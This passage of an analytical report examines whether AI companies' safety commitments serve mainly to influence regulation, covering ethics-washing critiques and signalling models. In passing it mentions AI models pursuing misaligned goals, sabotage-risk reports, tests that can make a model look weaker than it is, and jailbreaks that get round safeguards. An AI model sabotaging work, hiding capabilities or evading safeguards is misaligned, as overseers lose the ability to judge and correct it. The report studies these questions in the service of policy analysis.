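# AI companies' published safety commitments as instruments of regulatory influence

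## What AI companies promise in public, and how they can influence law

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents about how they intend to behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes how its models should treat users. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a policy on what it will do once a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, have their own documents, and several of these companies have signed promises with governments. The law did not require most of this when it began. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had started to turn some practices into legal requirements.

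The companies that publish safety commitments also lobby the governments that are deciding how strictly to regulate them. This raises the suspicion that the commitments serve mainly to make officials more likely to believe the companies. The suspicion does not assume bad faith, since even a company that kept every promise could find its promises useful when legislators decide how much to leave to its own judgement.

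### Three kinds of safety commitment

AI companies' safety commitments differ a lot in how far anyone could hold a company to them. The loosest kind is the value statement, a list of principles that a company says it follows, without measurable duties. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, is mostly of this kind. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as including attention to the circumstances of the people a model affects and work they can rely on, but it would be hard to tell when OpenAI had broken a commitment like this.

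The label fits the Model Spec imperfectly, because the Spec also contains hard rules that users cannot switch off and a few promises about OpenAI's own conduct. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI announced tests that compare its models with the text. But it also said that when training teaches a model to depart from the Spec, the company treats the mismatch as a serious bug and may fix it by changing either the model's behaviour or the Spec. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), OpenAI conceded in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version.

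A government pledge is a voluntary promise that companies make to or with a government, without legal force of its own. In a recent example, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee, and that the accord created no new regulatory requirements.

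Frontier safety frameworks are more specific. A framework is a company policy that names dangerous AI capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards or pauses that follow. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.) Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy "a voluntary framework", so it has no more legal force than the Model Spec. But much of a framework consists of conditional sentences (if a model can do this, the company will do that), and those with a defined trigger already look much like sections of a statute.

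### The parts of a framework clause

Anthropic's policy, as it stood at the start of February 2026, included a clause of this kind. As Anthropic (2026) summarised it in its log of policy updates, the clause required the company to write an "affirmative case" once a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. The case had to identify the most immediate risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals, which are goals its developers did not intend, and explain how the company had reduced those risks.

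The *capability threshold*, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. Anthropic set it in March 2025, when it split its existing thresholds for AI research into two levels. The higher level concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The worry behind both is that a model able to do AI research could speed up the development of its successors so much that people could not keep up with checking them.

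The *test* is how the company determines whether a model has crossed the line. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its new model that month, had not crossed it, but added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Procedural details of testing can matter too. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, but leaving out those techniques can make a model look weaker than it is, possibly weak enough that the company wrongly concludes it hasn't crossed the line.

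The *safeguard* in this clause is a written argument, but other clauses have required something more expensive. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, certain thresholds required Anthropic to move up to a standard called ASL-3, for which it planned tighter protection against theft of the model, filters that check questions and answers in real time, and a procedure for quickly closing any gap that users find in the filters. Two clauses with the same structure can therefore cost a company very different amounts. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had found that the clause did not require one. It had promised such reports a few months earlier, when it launched the previous model. It may have acted out of conscientiousness or concern for its reputation, and the report alone is not enough to determine which.

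Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 itself and decided whether it crossed the threshold, writing in the log, "Our determination is that Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross this threshold." From April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission, could request external review of the company's risk reports and approve its choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists limitations and includes a review of the assessment by Claude.

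Anthropic also has the power to amend the clause. Two weeks after the finding on Opus 4.6, the company replaced the whole policy with a "comprehensive rewrite", and by July the policy had reached version 3.4. Anthropic calls it a living document and logs each change in public. Some of the changes are small but consequential. In April, readers pointed out that the new wording for the AI research threshold, which referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, could mean progress in what AI systems can do or in the productivity of researchers. Anthropic specified that it meant the former. The distinction matters because a model might well cross one of those thresholds but not the other.

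When a legislature writes a clause like this into law, it normally divides these jobs. Legislators or an agency set the threshold, an inspector or auditor may check the test, and a court settles disputes. Under a voluntary framework, one company does nearly all of these jobs. A bill that copies the framework's thresholds and safeguards but leaves the deciding and amending to the company omits the more demanding part of regulation, which is giving those jobs to others.

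### From a company to a law

A company's published policy can affect law only if someone brings it, or the ideas in it, to the people who write the rules. Companies can do this in several ways, which leave very different evidence. The table covers the United States, where all six companies have their headquarters.

| Route | What the company does | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Staff or hired lobbyists talk to legislators, their aides or agency officials | Quarterly filings on spending, issues and the chambers or agencies contacted, without the content of any conversation |
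| Testimony | An executive or expert answers questions at a hearing | The written statement, and usually a video or transcript |
| Written comments | The company responds to an agency's request for views | Usually the full text, in the agency's public docket |
| Draft text | The company offers wording for a bill or an amendment | Usually nothing, unless the company publishes the text or someone leaks it |
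| Standards bodies | Engineers help to write technical standards that laws or regulators later refer to | The finished standard; often not the drafts, or who proposed which words |
| Election spending | The company or its executives give to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, independently of candidates | Donors and spending, in filings with the Federal Election Commission, although a non-profit donor may keep its own funders private |

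Testimony and written comments leave the best records, but companies know the public is listening, so a study of those alone will show companies at their most careful. Draft text is closest to the law itself and the hardest to trace, because Congress records who sponsored a bill but not who first wrote its definitions. Companies occasionally do this work publicly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline of a federal AI law in November 2026.

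These routes can also overlap. Mascellino reports that the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The text leaves open later codification, which would turn voluntary practices into legal duties. If that happened, wording that competitors had agreed on among themselves could become law with no docket to show how they arrived at it.

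A safety commitment helps a company more on some of these routes than on others. At a hearing, an executive can cite it when a senator asks why anyone should trust the company. In drafting and standards work, it supplies ready-made definitions and thresholds, which helps a legislative office with a small staff and no engineers. It does very little for election spending, because an advertisement can help unseat a legislator whether or not anyone believes the donor's safety policy. A company that relied heavily on super PACs would therefore get much of its influence without needing credibility.

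### Purpose, use and effect

Saying that safety commitments are "mainly" credibility assets combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is about purpose, or why a company wrote its commitments, and evidence for it comes from internal drafts and the writers' own accounts. The second is about use, or what the company's staff do with the commitments when they deal with officials, and evidence for it comes from lobbying filings, transcripts and dockets. The third is about effect, or what turned out differently, in law or in the company's own practice, because the commitments existed. Effect is the hardest to establish because it requires a comparison with a world in which the company had published nothing.

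AI companies usually have more than one purpose in publishing safety commitments. OpenAI names policymakers among the intended readers of its Model Spec, and one of the three goals listed at the top of the document is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate". In business, that phrase usually means the public and official tolerance a company needs to keep operating. Legal, communications and global affairs staff help to shape the text, but so do researchers and engineers. OpenAI also usually aims the Spec at behaviour no more than about three months ahead of its current models, which would be an odd choice if the document were meant only for show. Anthropic has said since 2023 that it wants to offer an example that others might draw on for their own policies. Its safety goals also include a policy item. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports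 that the company's October roadmap schedules a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed. Both companies plainly intend these documents partly to influence outsiders, but even the people involved may not know whether that is the main purpose.

Anthropic's policy on outside evaluators shows how a policy's purpose, use and effect can differ. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators access much like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its competitors. The reason he gives is safety, pursued partly by example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice attracts recruits and customers until others feel they have to match it. Even if that reason is entirely sincere, the policy also serves as a lobbying argument, because the same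 essay proposes five principles for federal legislation, including embedded evaluators, and presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". The essay also announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported. This gives Anthropic a commercial interest in the legislation too, since a company that has already slowed down loses less ground if the law makes its rivals slow down as well.

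Other people can use a company's promise in ways the company did not choose. When Amodei signed the White House accord, he told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took him to mean that the matter was closed. An official could cite the companies' signatures as a reason to do no more. If Sacks's view prevails in Washington, a promise from a company that wants legislation will have helped to delay it.

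A safety framework written purely to please officials could still affect what a company does, because it tells staff in writing what the company has undertaken to do, and some of them might believe it. Anthropic has a procedure through which employees can report suspected violations of its scaling policy, with rules against retaliation, and in early 2026 it added a way for them to make informal inquiries first. A report could change how the company tests or releases a model, whatever its executives had in mind when they published the policy.

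## The charge of ethics washing, and how it could be tested

Years before frontier safety frameworks existed, critics suspected that technology companies' promises were a lobbying tool. They called this ethics washing, meaning the use of ethical language or institutions to appear responsible and so avoid binding rules or real change. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. The term spread quickly, and Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, assumes that most people now know it. Harcourt compares the practice to "getting a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor".

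### The early critics

Wagner blamed policymakers as much as companies. Nearly everyone agreed that something had to be done about new technologies, but few could say what, and ethics was an easier option than legislation. Wagner reports that a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing at a conference panel how ethical the company was. She took no responsibility for a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and blamed the British government instead. Wagner saw a related confusion in the European Commission, which was planning AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter was already law, and restating its contents as ethics produced what Wagner called "potential fundamental rights", which nobody could enforce.

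Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group that wrote the Commission's April 2019 guidelines, told Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines* that he and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando were assigned to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members pressed the group to delete the term. By March, Metzinger (2019) was reporting in slides at the European Parliament that no non-negotiable red lines remained. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies and three from lobbying associations, while only four were experts in ethics.

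This is good evidence that industry representatives weakened the guidelines, though some of the deletions had other causes. A section on long-term risks was removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw over it. In an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also said they were the best in the world on their subject.

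Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, made a broader accusation in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). Companies were paying for much of the academic work on "ethical AI", and Ochigame argued that the work suited their effort to avoid legal restrictions. A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict or ban its use. According to Ochigame, the industry supports the first two and opposes the third. In 2019, for example, San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for milder laws that would require tests for bias. Large firms may prefer a mild law to none, because they can afford compliance specialists more easily than small ones can, so a company doesn't refute the charge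 merely by asking for regulation.

Ochigame's main first-hand example is less clear-cut. The Partnership on AI, a body that five large technology companies founded, drafted a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Researchers at the Media Lab objected that the draft treated bias in these tools as a technical fault that better data could fix, and so helped to legitimise them. But none of the major companies in the Partnership sold such tools, so they had little direct commercial interest in them, though they may have wanted to set a precedent for other products.

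*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined the funding of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. Including graduate funding and past employment raised the figure to 32 (97%). But the share with direct funding was also 58% among all AI faculty whose funding was known, so the companies seem to have funded AI researchers in general rather than favoring ethicists.

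Abdalla and Abdalla compare this funding with the tobacco industry's support for research, which the industry used as proof of its social responsibility. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, partly because the harms of AI are harder to trace than deaths from smoking. They also note that historians know what tobacco executives intended because lawsuits exposed their internal documents, and nothing similar had happened to the technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore do not claim that the companies influenced academia on purpose.

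### From ethics to safety frameworks

AI companies now talk much more about safety than about ethics. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16 of them. In 2024 the articles used "safe" and related words 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. A word count can't establish whether the safety language is a cover for anything, but it does mean that critics of today's companies have to examine their safety frameworks too.

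In the newer version of the charge, these frameworks are ordinary corporate lobbying. Building the most capable models takes enormous investment, and investors expect a return, so a company will drop any policy that seriously hurts its profits. For the same reason, it won't keep paying a policy team to propose laws that would hurt them. A framework can still benefit the company by reassuring officials and, if they legislate anyway, giving them a first draft the company wrote. In most industries, people who did this work would be called lobbyists. The argument probably overstates how tightly investors control these companies. Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models is hard to reconcile with the argument, unless the company expects a law that slows its rivals too.

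In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a more careful case in September, responding to Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He concentrates on the plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, which Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it. He argues that an evaluator working at Anthropic for a fraction of the staff's pay would eventually apply for a job there, and that one on equal pay would depend on people invested in the company. He instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

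Karpf says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, but he also says that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to adopt Anthropic's testing and auditing practices, which is different from self-regulation. Karpf has better support for his criticism that a company that designs the rules for its own industry will tend to choose rules it already meets.

### The argument in four premises

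These critics differ in their targets and their evidence, but most of what they say fits one argument:

1. Safety commitments are cheap. A company can publish one, and later change it, at little cost.
2. Officials give safety commitments weight when they decide whether and how to regulate.
3. That weight displaces law, so that binding rules arrive later or weaker than they otherwise would.
4. Companies foresee this when they publish their commitments or decide to keep them.

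If all four are true, companies use safety commitments to influence regulation. But this may not be the commitments' main function, because the same document might do even more for safety.

The claim that safety commitments take little effort fits value statements best, since a list of principles requires little beyond the time to write it. For frontier safety frameworks, the claim rests on each company's power to judge and amend its own policy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, rates the laboratories' accountability as "failing". But following a framework may take much more work than publishing it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic wanted its models to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round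 a model's safeguards) on the subject of chemical or biological weapons. Staff had to build filters into the company's live systems, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints when they blocked harmless requests, and get partner platforms to use them too.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have managed this without something like its policy. He is an employee writing about his own project, so his claim should be discounted somewhat, but he also says he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, which one wouldn't expect if he were only promoting the policy. A critic can reply that a company that can rewrite its policy keeps up such efforts only for as long as it chooses. The question then is how much abandoning a promise would hurt the company, which depends on how many people notice and how much they mind.

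The claim that officials give commitments weight is hard to reconcile with the claim that commitments demand little of companies. An official who knows that a promise demands nothing of the company has little reason to believe it, and legislators are used to discounting what companies tell them. But some officials may lack the expertise to tell a serious framework from an empty one. Others may not need to believe the promise if they want an excuse not to legislate. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that politicians, too, sometimes cultivate ethics as a substitute for regulation, and Wagner wrote of governments "unable or unwilling" to regulate properly. This answers the objection but weakens the charge, since an official looking for an excuse would probably have found another one.

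Displacement is the hardest of the four premises to establish. The EU group, which also had to advise on AI laws, seems to offer a direct case. Klöver and Fanta report that it stopped discussing those laws in November 2018 because of fears that the ethics guidelines would be late. Work on ethics did delay work on law, though the stated reason was the timetable. The delay was also temporary, as the EU adopted a binding AI Act in 2024. The Act prohibits some forms of social scoring, one of the practices on Metzinger's deleted list. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, mentions the argument that using ethics to avoid law is short-sighted because "sooner or later legislation tends to catch up", but adds that delay can do a lot of damage in the meantime.

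A stronger objection to the charge is that commitments sometimes lead to laws. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Defenders of the charge answer that a mild law can displace a strict one. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) defines ethics washing as an effort to avoid regulation that would require "substantive concessions", so a company could welcome a law that requires little and still fit the definition. But this answer can fit any outcome, since critics can say that the commitments prevented a law if none passes and weakened it if one does. To avoid this problem, a critic has to name a stricter law that had a realistic chance of passing and show that officials gave it up at least partly because of what companies had promised.

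Evidence of foresight, by contrast, is easy to find. Karnofsky lists feeding into regulation as one of the original goals of responsible scaling policies. He reasoned that governments would find it easier to require a safeguard if many companies had already adopted it. He hoped voluntary practice would become a minimum for regulation if political will was strong, and expected it might be the best anyone could get if political will was weak. So at least one of the people behind these policies foresaw and wanted their influence on law, but he wanted them to make binding rules easier to pass. The fourth premise requires companies to foresee that the policies would make such rules harder to pass. A company could share Karnofsky's hope and still notice that its policy made legislators less anxious, and published statements of purpose are unlikely to show which consideration weighed more.

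### What the charge does not imply

Some critics go further and treat ethical work inside companies as worthless. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argues that these critics make the same mistake as companies that use ethics as decoration, because both reduce moral philosophy to a public relations tool. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way of comparing policies, including the policy of letting an industry regulate itself. van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, describes a similar split among academics, some of whom want to replace ethics with other tools while others defend it. Bietti's point also applies to safety frameworks. Someone who assumes that every framework is a façade has no basis for preferring a good one to a bad one, and no reason to ask a company to improve the one it has.

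Floridi distinguishes several abuses that the phrase "ethics washing" can cover. Ethics shopping is choosing whichever principles justify what a company already does. Ethics bluewashing, his counterpart to greenwashing, is making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical than one is. Ethics lobbying is exploiting ethics to delay, revise, replace or avoid "good and necessary legislation" or its enforcement. A company can do any of these without the others. It might follow its safety framework fully and still cite it to stop a bill, which would be lobbying without bluewashing. It might also mislead customers about safety when no bill was pending. This report is mainly about lobbying, which is hard to identify under Floridi's definition because one must first decide whether the legislation was good and necessary. A company that cites its framework against a badly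 drafted bill may be helping legislators.

Floridi also describes when self-regulation properly complements the law. It can address matters that no legislation covers yet, help interpret a vague legal duty, or lead a company to do better than the law requires. Frontier safety frameworks began in the first of these roles.

### Why nobody has to be insincere

The charge of ethics washing can hold even if everyone who wrote a commitment meant it, though it is often put as an accusation of lying. Ochigame attended a meeting at which Joichi Ito, then head of the Media Lab, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and of the Partnership on AI, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Both said their first intentions had been nobler. Ito thought it was "just taking the trajectory that these things take". Abdalla and Abdalla likewise think research funding distorts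 academic work whether or not the funder intends it.

This can happen through selection. Suppose a company employs ten people who sincerely disagree about which safety rules make sense. Managers will find it easier to approve proposals that cost little and please officials, and the people who made those proposals will tend to get promoted. After a few years, the company's published policy may suit its lobbyists very well, even though everyone who worked on it believed what they wrote. The policy's influence on officials would then help explain why it takes that form, which would make the influence a function of the policy rather than a side effect. Even honest testimony about motives therefore can't settle the question, so critics have to look at what companies do.

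### Five tests

If safety commitments mainly serve to influence regulation, we would expect companies to write, keep and change them differently than if they mainly serve safety. The table lists five places to look for these differences. "Regulatory threat" means how likely a company thinks new binding rules are and how strict it expects them to be.

| Test | Prediction if the main function is influence | Prediction if the main function is safety |
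|---|---|---|
| Timing | New commitments cluster just before votes, hearings and summits | New commitments follow new models and new evidence of danger |
| Escape clauses | Broad, inconspicuous and easy to use | Narrow, prominent and embarrassing to use |
| Lobbying | The company opposes laws that would require what it has promised | The company accepts or supports such laws |
| Regulatory threat | Commitments weaken when the threat falls | Commitments change with the evidence on risks and safeguards |
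| Unseen costs | The company spends on measures that officials can see | The company also pays for measures that no official would notice |

For *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics. An average over all AI companies could hide these differences, so the tests need to be applied to each company separately.

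The timing of a commitment is easy to check but can be misleading. Ochigame lists company principles beside the scandals of 2018, and some of the dates fit the charge. Google published its "responsible practices" in June, three months after news broke of its work on military computer vision. But Microsoft published its principles in January, before that year's news of its contract with the US immigration authorities. Agreed deadlines also make timing harder to interpret. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) recounts that 16 companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. A framework that appeared just before Paris may only show that a company met its deadline, so commitments made without a scheduled date are better evidence.

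An escape clause, which lets a company set a promise aside under certain conditions, is weak evidence of ethics washing on its own. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, recommended such clauses in 2023 so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind careless ones. But METR attached conditions: a company using the clause should already have tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Those conditions would make a company reluctant to use the clause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as binding. If the promise served to influence regulation, that arrangement would help, because officials would hear the promise and miss the exception. But careless drafting could produce the same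 arrangement, so it also matters whether a company corrects the misunderstanding once it learns of it.

The lobbying test is the most direct of the five, but it has to be applied provision by provision. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a 2025 forum post, accuses Anthropic of working to weaken bills in California and New York while presenting itself as a supporter of oversight. The provisions it allegedly targeted included mandatory safety plans and a new independent agency. A company that has published a safety plan but opposes a duty to have one needs a good explanation, whereas it can oppose a new agency without contradicting itself. Support for a law is weaker evidence than opposition, because a company might back a rule it already follows either to burden its competitors, as Karpf suspects of Anthropic, or because it wants everyone to be safer.

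Testing whether commitments weaken with the regulatory threat requires moments when the threat clearly changed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points to the January 2025 executive order that revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements. The threat from American states and the EU did not necessarily fall at the same time, so the test works best for promises aimed at Washington. Even a sincere company might give up some promises when it loses hope of a law that would bind its rivals. Anthropic's main justification for its 2026 rewrite, as Williams and Freund summarise it, is that a company which slows down alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. Karnofsky denies that fading hopes of regulation prompted the rewrite, since in his view they had faded well before. Which promises a company drops is better evidence of its sincerity than when it drops them.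 A sincere company should keep those worth keeping whatever its rivals do, such as honest reports on the risks of its own models, even when officials have stopped reading them.

Spending that officials wouldn't notice comes closest to separating the two functions, because it can't help a company gain credibility with them. The company might still have commercial reasons for it, such as keeping customers or avoiding lawsuits, so the best cases are measures whose absence neither customers nor officials would notice. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's old policy led it to concentrate on a few prominent security measures, including limits on how much data can leave its network, and to neglect what he calls the "unsexy" side of security. A policy meant to influence officials would produce that pattern, but so would a sincere policy whose staff worked hardest on whatever the text named. Outsiders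 will rarely be able to use public documents to tell which explanation is right, and will need budgets, the accounts of former employees or, as with tobacco, papers that come out in court.

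## When a safety promise gives a regulator real information

An official reading a company's safety pledge wants to learn how careful the company is, which the company knows far better than the official does. But careful and careless companies can publish the same pledge, and both have reasons to. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly using job applicants and governments in a crisis as examples. Their models give fairly exact conditions for when a promise should change an official's mind, and probably few AI safety commitments meet them.

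### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't check. It can still be useful. For example, a passenger who gives a taxi driver an address has no reason to lie, because both want to reach the right house. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. When the two sides have the same interests, there is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side would gain by leaving on its own) in which the sender reveals everything. When one side's gain is the other's loss, the receiver learns nothing from the messages.

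*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case where a sender's and a receiver's interests partly align. The sender knows a fact, such as how dangerous a product is, and sends the receiver a message. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in.

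Formally, the danger of a company's model is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the strictness of the rules is a number *a*. The regulator wants *a* to equal θ and loses (*a* − θ)². The company wants rules milder by 0.1, so it loses (*a* − θ + 0.1)². The regulator can't trust an exact report. If it believed every figure, a company whose model had a danger of 0.5 would report 0.4. The regulator would learn to add 0.1 to each figure, and the company would then report 0.3.

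Two vague reports, "low" and "high", can be credible. The cutoff between them is 0.7, the point where the company doesn't mind which one it sends. The regulator answers "low" with a strictness of 0.35 and "high" with 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company whose model is at 0.7 wants a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both. "Low" therefore covers 70% of the possibilities, including some quite dangerous models. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that the receiver can learn more when the two sides' preferences are closer. If the company in this example wanted rules milder by 0.25 or more than the regulator does, the regulator would learn nothing from its reports.

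Judging a company's character is usually even harder for an official, because careful and careless companies both prefer lighter rules. If a company could get lighter rules just by publishing a sentence, both kinds would publish it. A value statement such as OpenAI's commitment to "care" is close to that kind of sentence.

### Costs that a careless company won't pay

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) traces the usual solution to the economist Michael Spence, who modelled education as a signal in 1973. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if able people find it easier to get a degree, employers can use degrees to identify them, even if the students learned nothing useful. Let *B* be the benefit of being seen as careful (or able), *c* the cost of the signal to those who really are, and *C* its cost to the others. The signal separates the two groups when *c* < *B*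 < *C*.

A safety promise can be expensive and still not help a regulator tell careful companies from careless ones. If both kinds of company had to pay 5 for something they each valued at 6, both would pay. A large donation to a safety institute might therefore be poor evidence that the donor is careful.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government can make its intentions credible. It can sink costs, by taking on an up-front cost *k*, such as the expense of mobilising troops, that it bears whatever it does next. Or it can tie its hands, so that it loses nothing if it keeps its word but suffers a penalty *P* if it backs down, for instance from voters. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits the idea of tying hands to Thomas Schelling, who proposed it in the 1950s as a way for the United States to make its threats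 believable.

An AI company sinks costs when it builds a testing laboratory. It ties its hands when it announces that it will stop at some capability threshold, provided that someone would punish it for continuing. In a territorial dispute, sunk costs signal a government's determination partly because a determined government values the territory more and so will spend more on it. Careful AI companies don't obviously value lighter rules more than careless ones do, so sunk spending is informative mainly when it buys something that only a careful company would want.

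Many real acts both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army costs money and also makes the government more likely to win a war, which strengthens its reasons to fight. Earlier models that treated the two mechanisms separately left no room for bluffing, but in Slantchev's model governments sometimes bluff. Similarly, the fact that a company has spent money on its promise is not enough to show that it is sincere.

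### A pledge in numbers

Suppose a regulator thinks that 40% of companies are careful. It offers companies that sign a safety pledge lighter rules, which are worth 6 to any company. Keeping the pledge costs a careful company 2, since it already does most of what the pledge requires. It costs a careless company 10.

If every signer has to keep the pledge, a careful company gains 4 by signing and a careless one loses 4. So only careful companies sign, and the regulator can be certain that any signer is careful.

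Most voluntary pledges are easier to break than that. Theorists have usually assumed either that lying is free or that it is impossible, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the two ends of a continuum. Suppose signing costs a careless company 1, the cost of writing and publicising a policy, and ignoring the policy carries a 30% chance of a penalty *P*. The penalty could be a court sanction, lost customers or a harsher law. The company signs whenever 1 + 0.3*P* is less than 6.

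| Penalty *P* | Cost of signing and cheating | What a careful company does | What a careless company does | Regulator's belief that a signer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Signs and cheats | Signs and cheats | 40% |
| 10 | 4 | Signs and keeps the pledge | Signs and cheats | 40% |
| 20 | 7 | Signs and keeps the pledge | Doesn't sign | 100% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which divides the share of companies that are careful and sign by the share that sign. At *P* = 10 everyone signs, so the regulator's belief that a signer is careful stays at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6), or 40%. The pledge becomes informative once *P* exceeds about 16.7. If *P* is below about 3.3, even careful companies would save money by cheating. In practice careless companies differ from one another, so the regulator's belief would rise gradually with *P* instead of jumping.

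At *P* = 10, giving lighter rules to every signer makes sense only if the regulator would accept a group of signers in which 40% are careful. It then learns nothing from the signatures, and companies sign because refusing would look suspicious. A regulator that wanted to be 50% sure a signer was careful could learn more by giving lighter rules to only two thirds of signers. Signing would then be worth 4 on average, exactly what it costs to sign and cheat, so careless companies would do equally well whether or not they signed. If two thirds of them signed, the regulator could be 50% sure that a signer was careful, up from 40%.

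To deter a careless company, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size has to exceed 5. With *P* still at 10, an outside auditor could make the pledge informative by raising the chance above 50%. But if a stricter bill made lighter rules worth 9, *P* would have to exceed 26.7 without the auditor. A pledge that companies sign to escape a serious bill is therefore weaker evidence of care than the same pledge signed when little was at stake, unless the threat also makes cheating riskier.

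### The freedom to amend

A company that may amend its pledge whenever it likes can do that instead of breaking it. Let *A* be the harm an amendment does to the company through criticism and lost trust. If the company can amend before anyone catches it, it will choose whichever option harms it less, so a company that signs without meaning to comply loses 1 plus the smaller of 0.3*P* and *A*.

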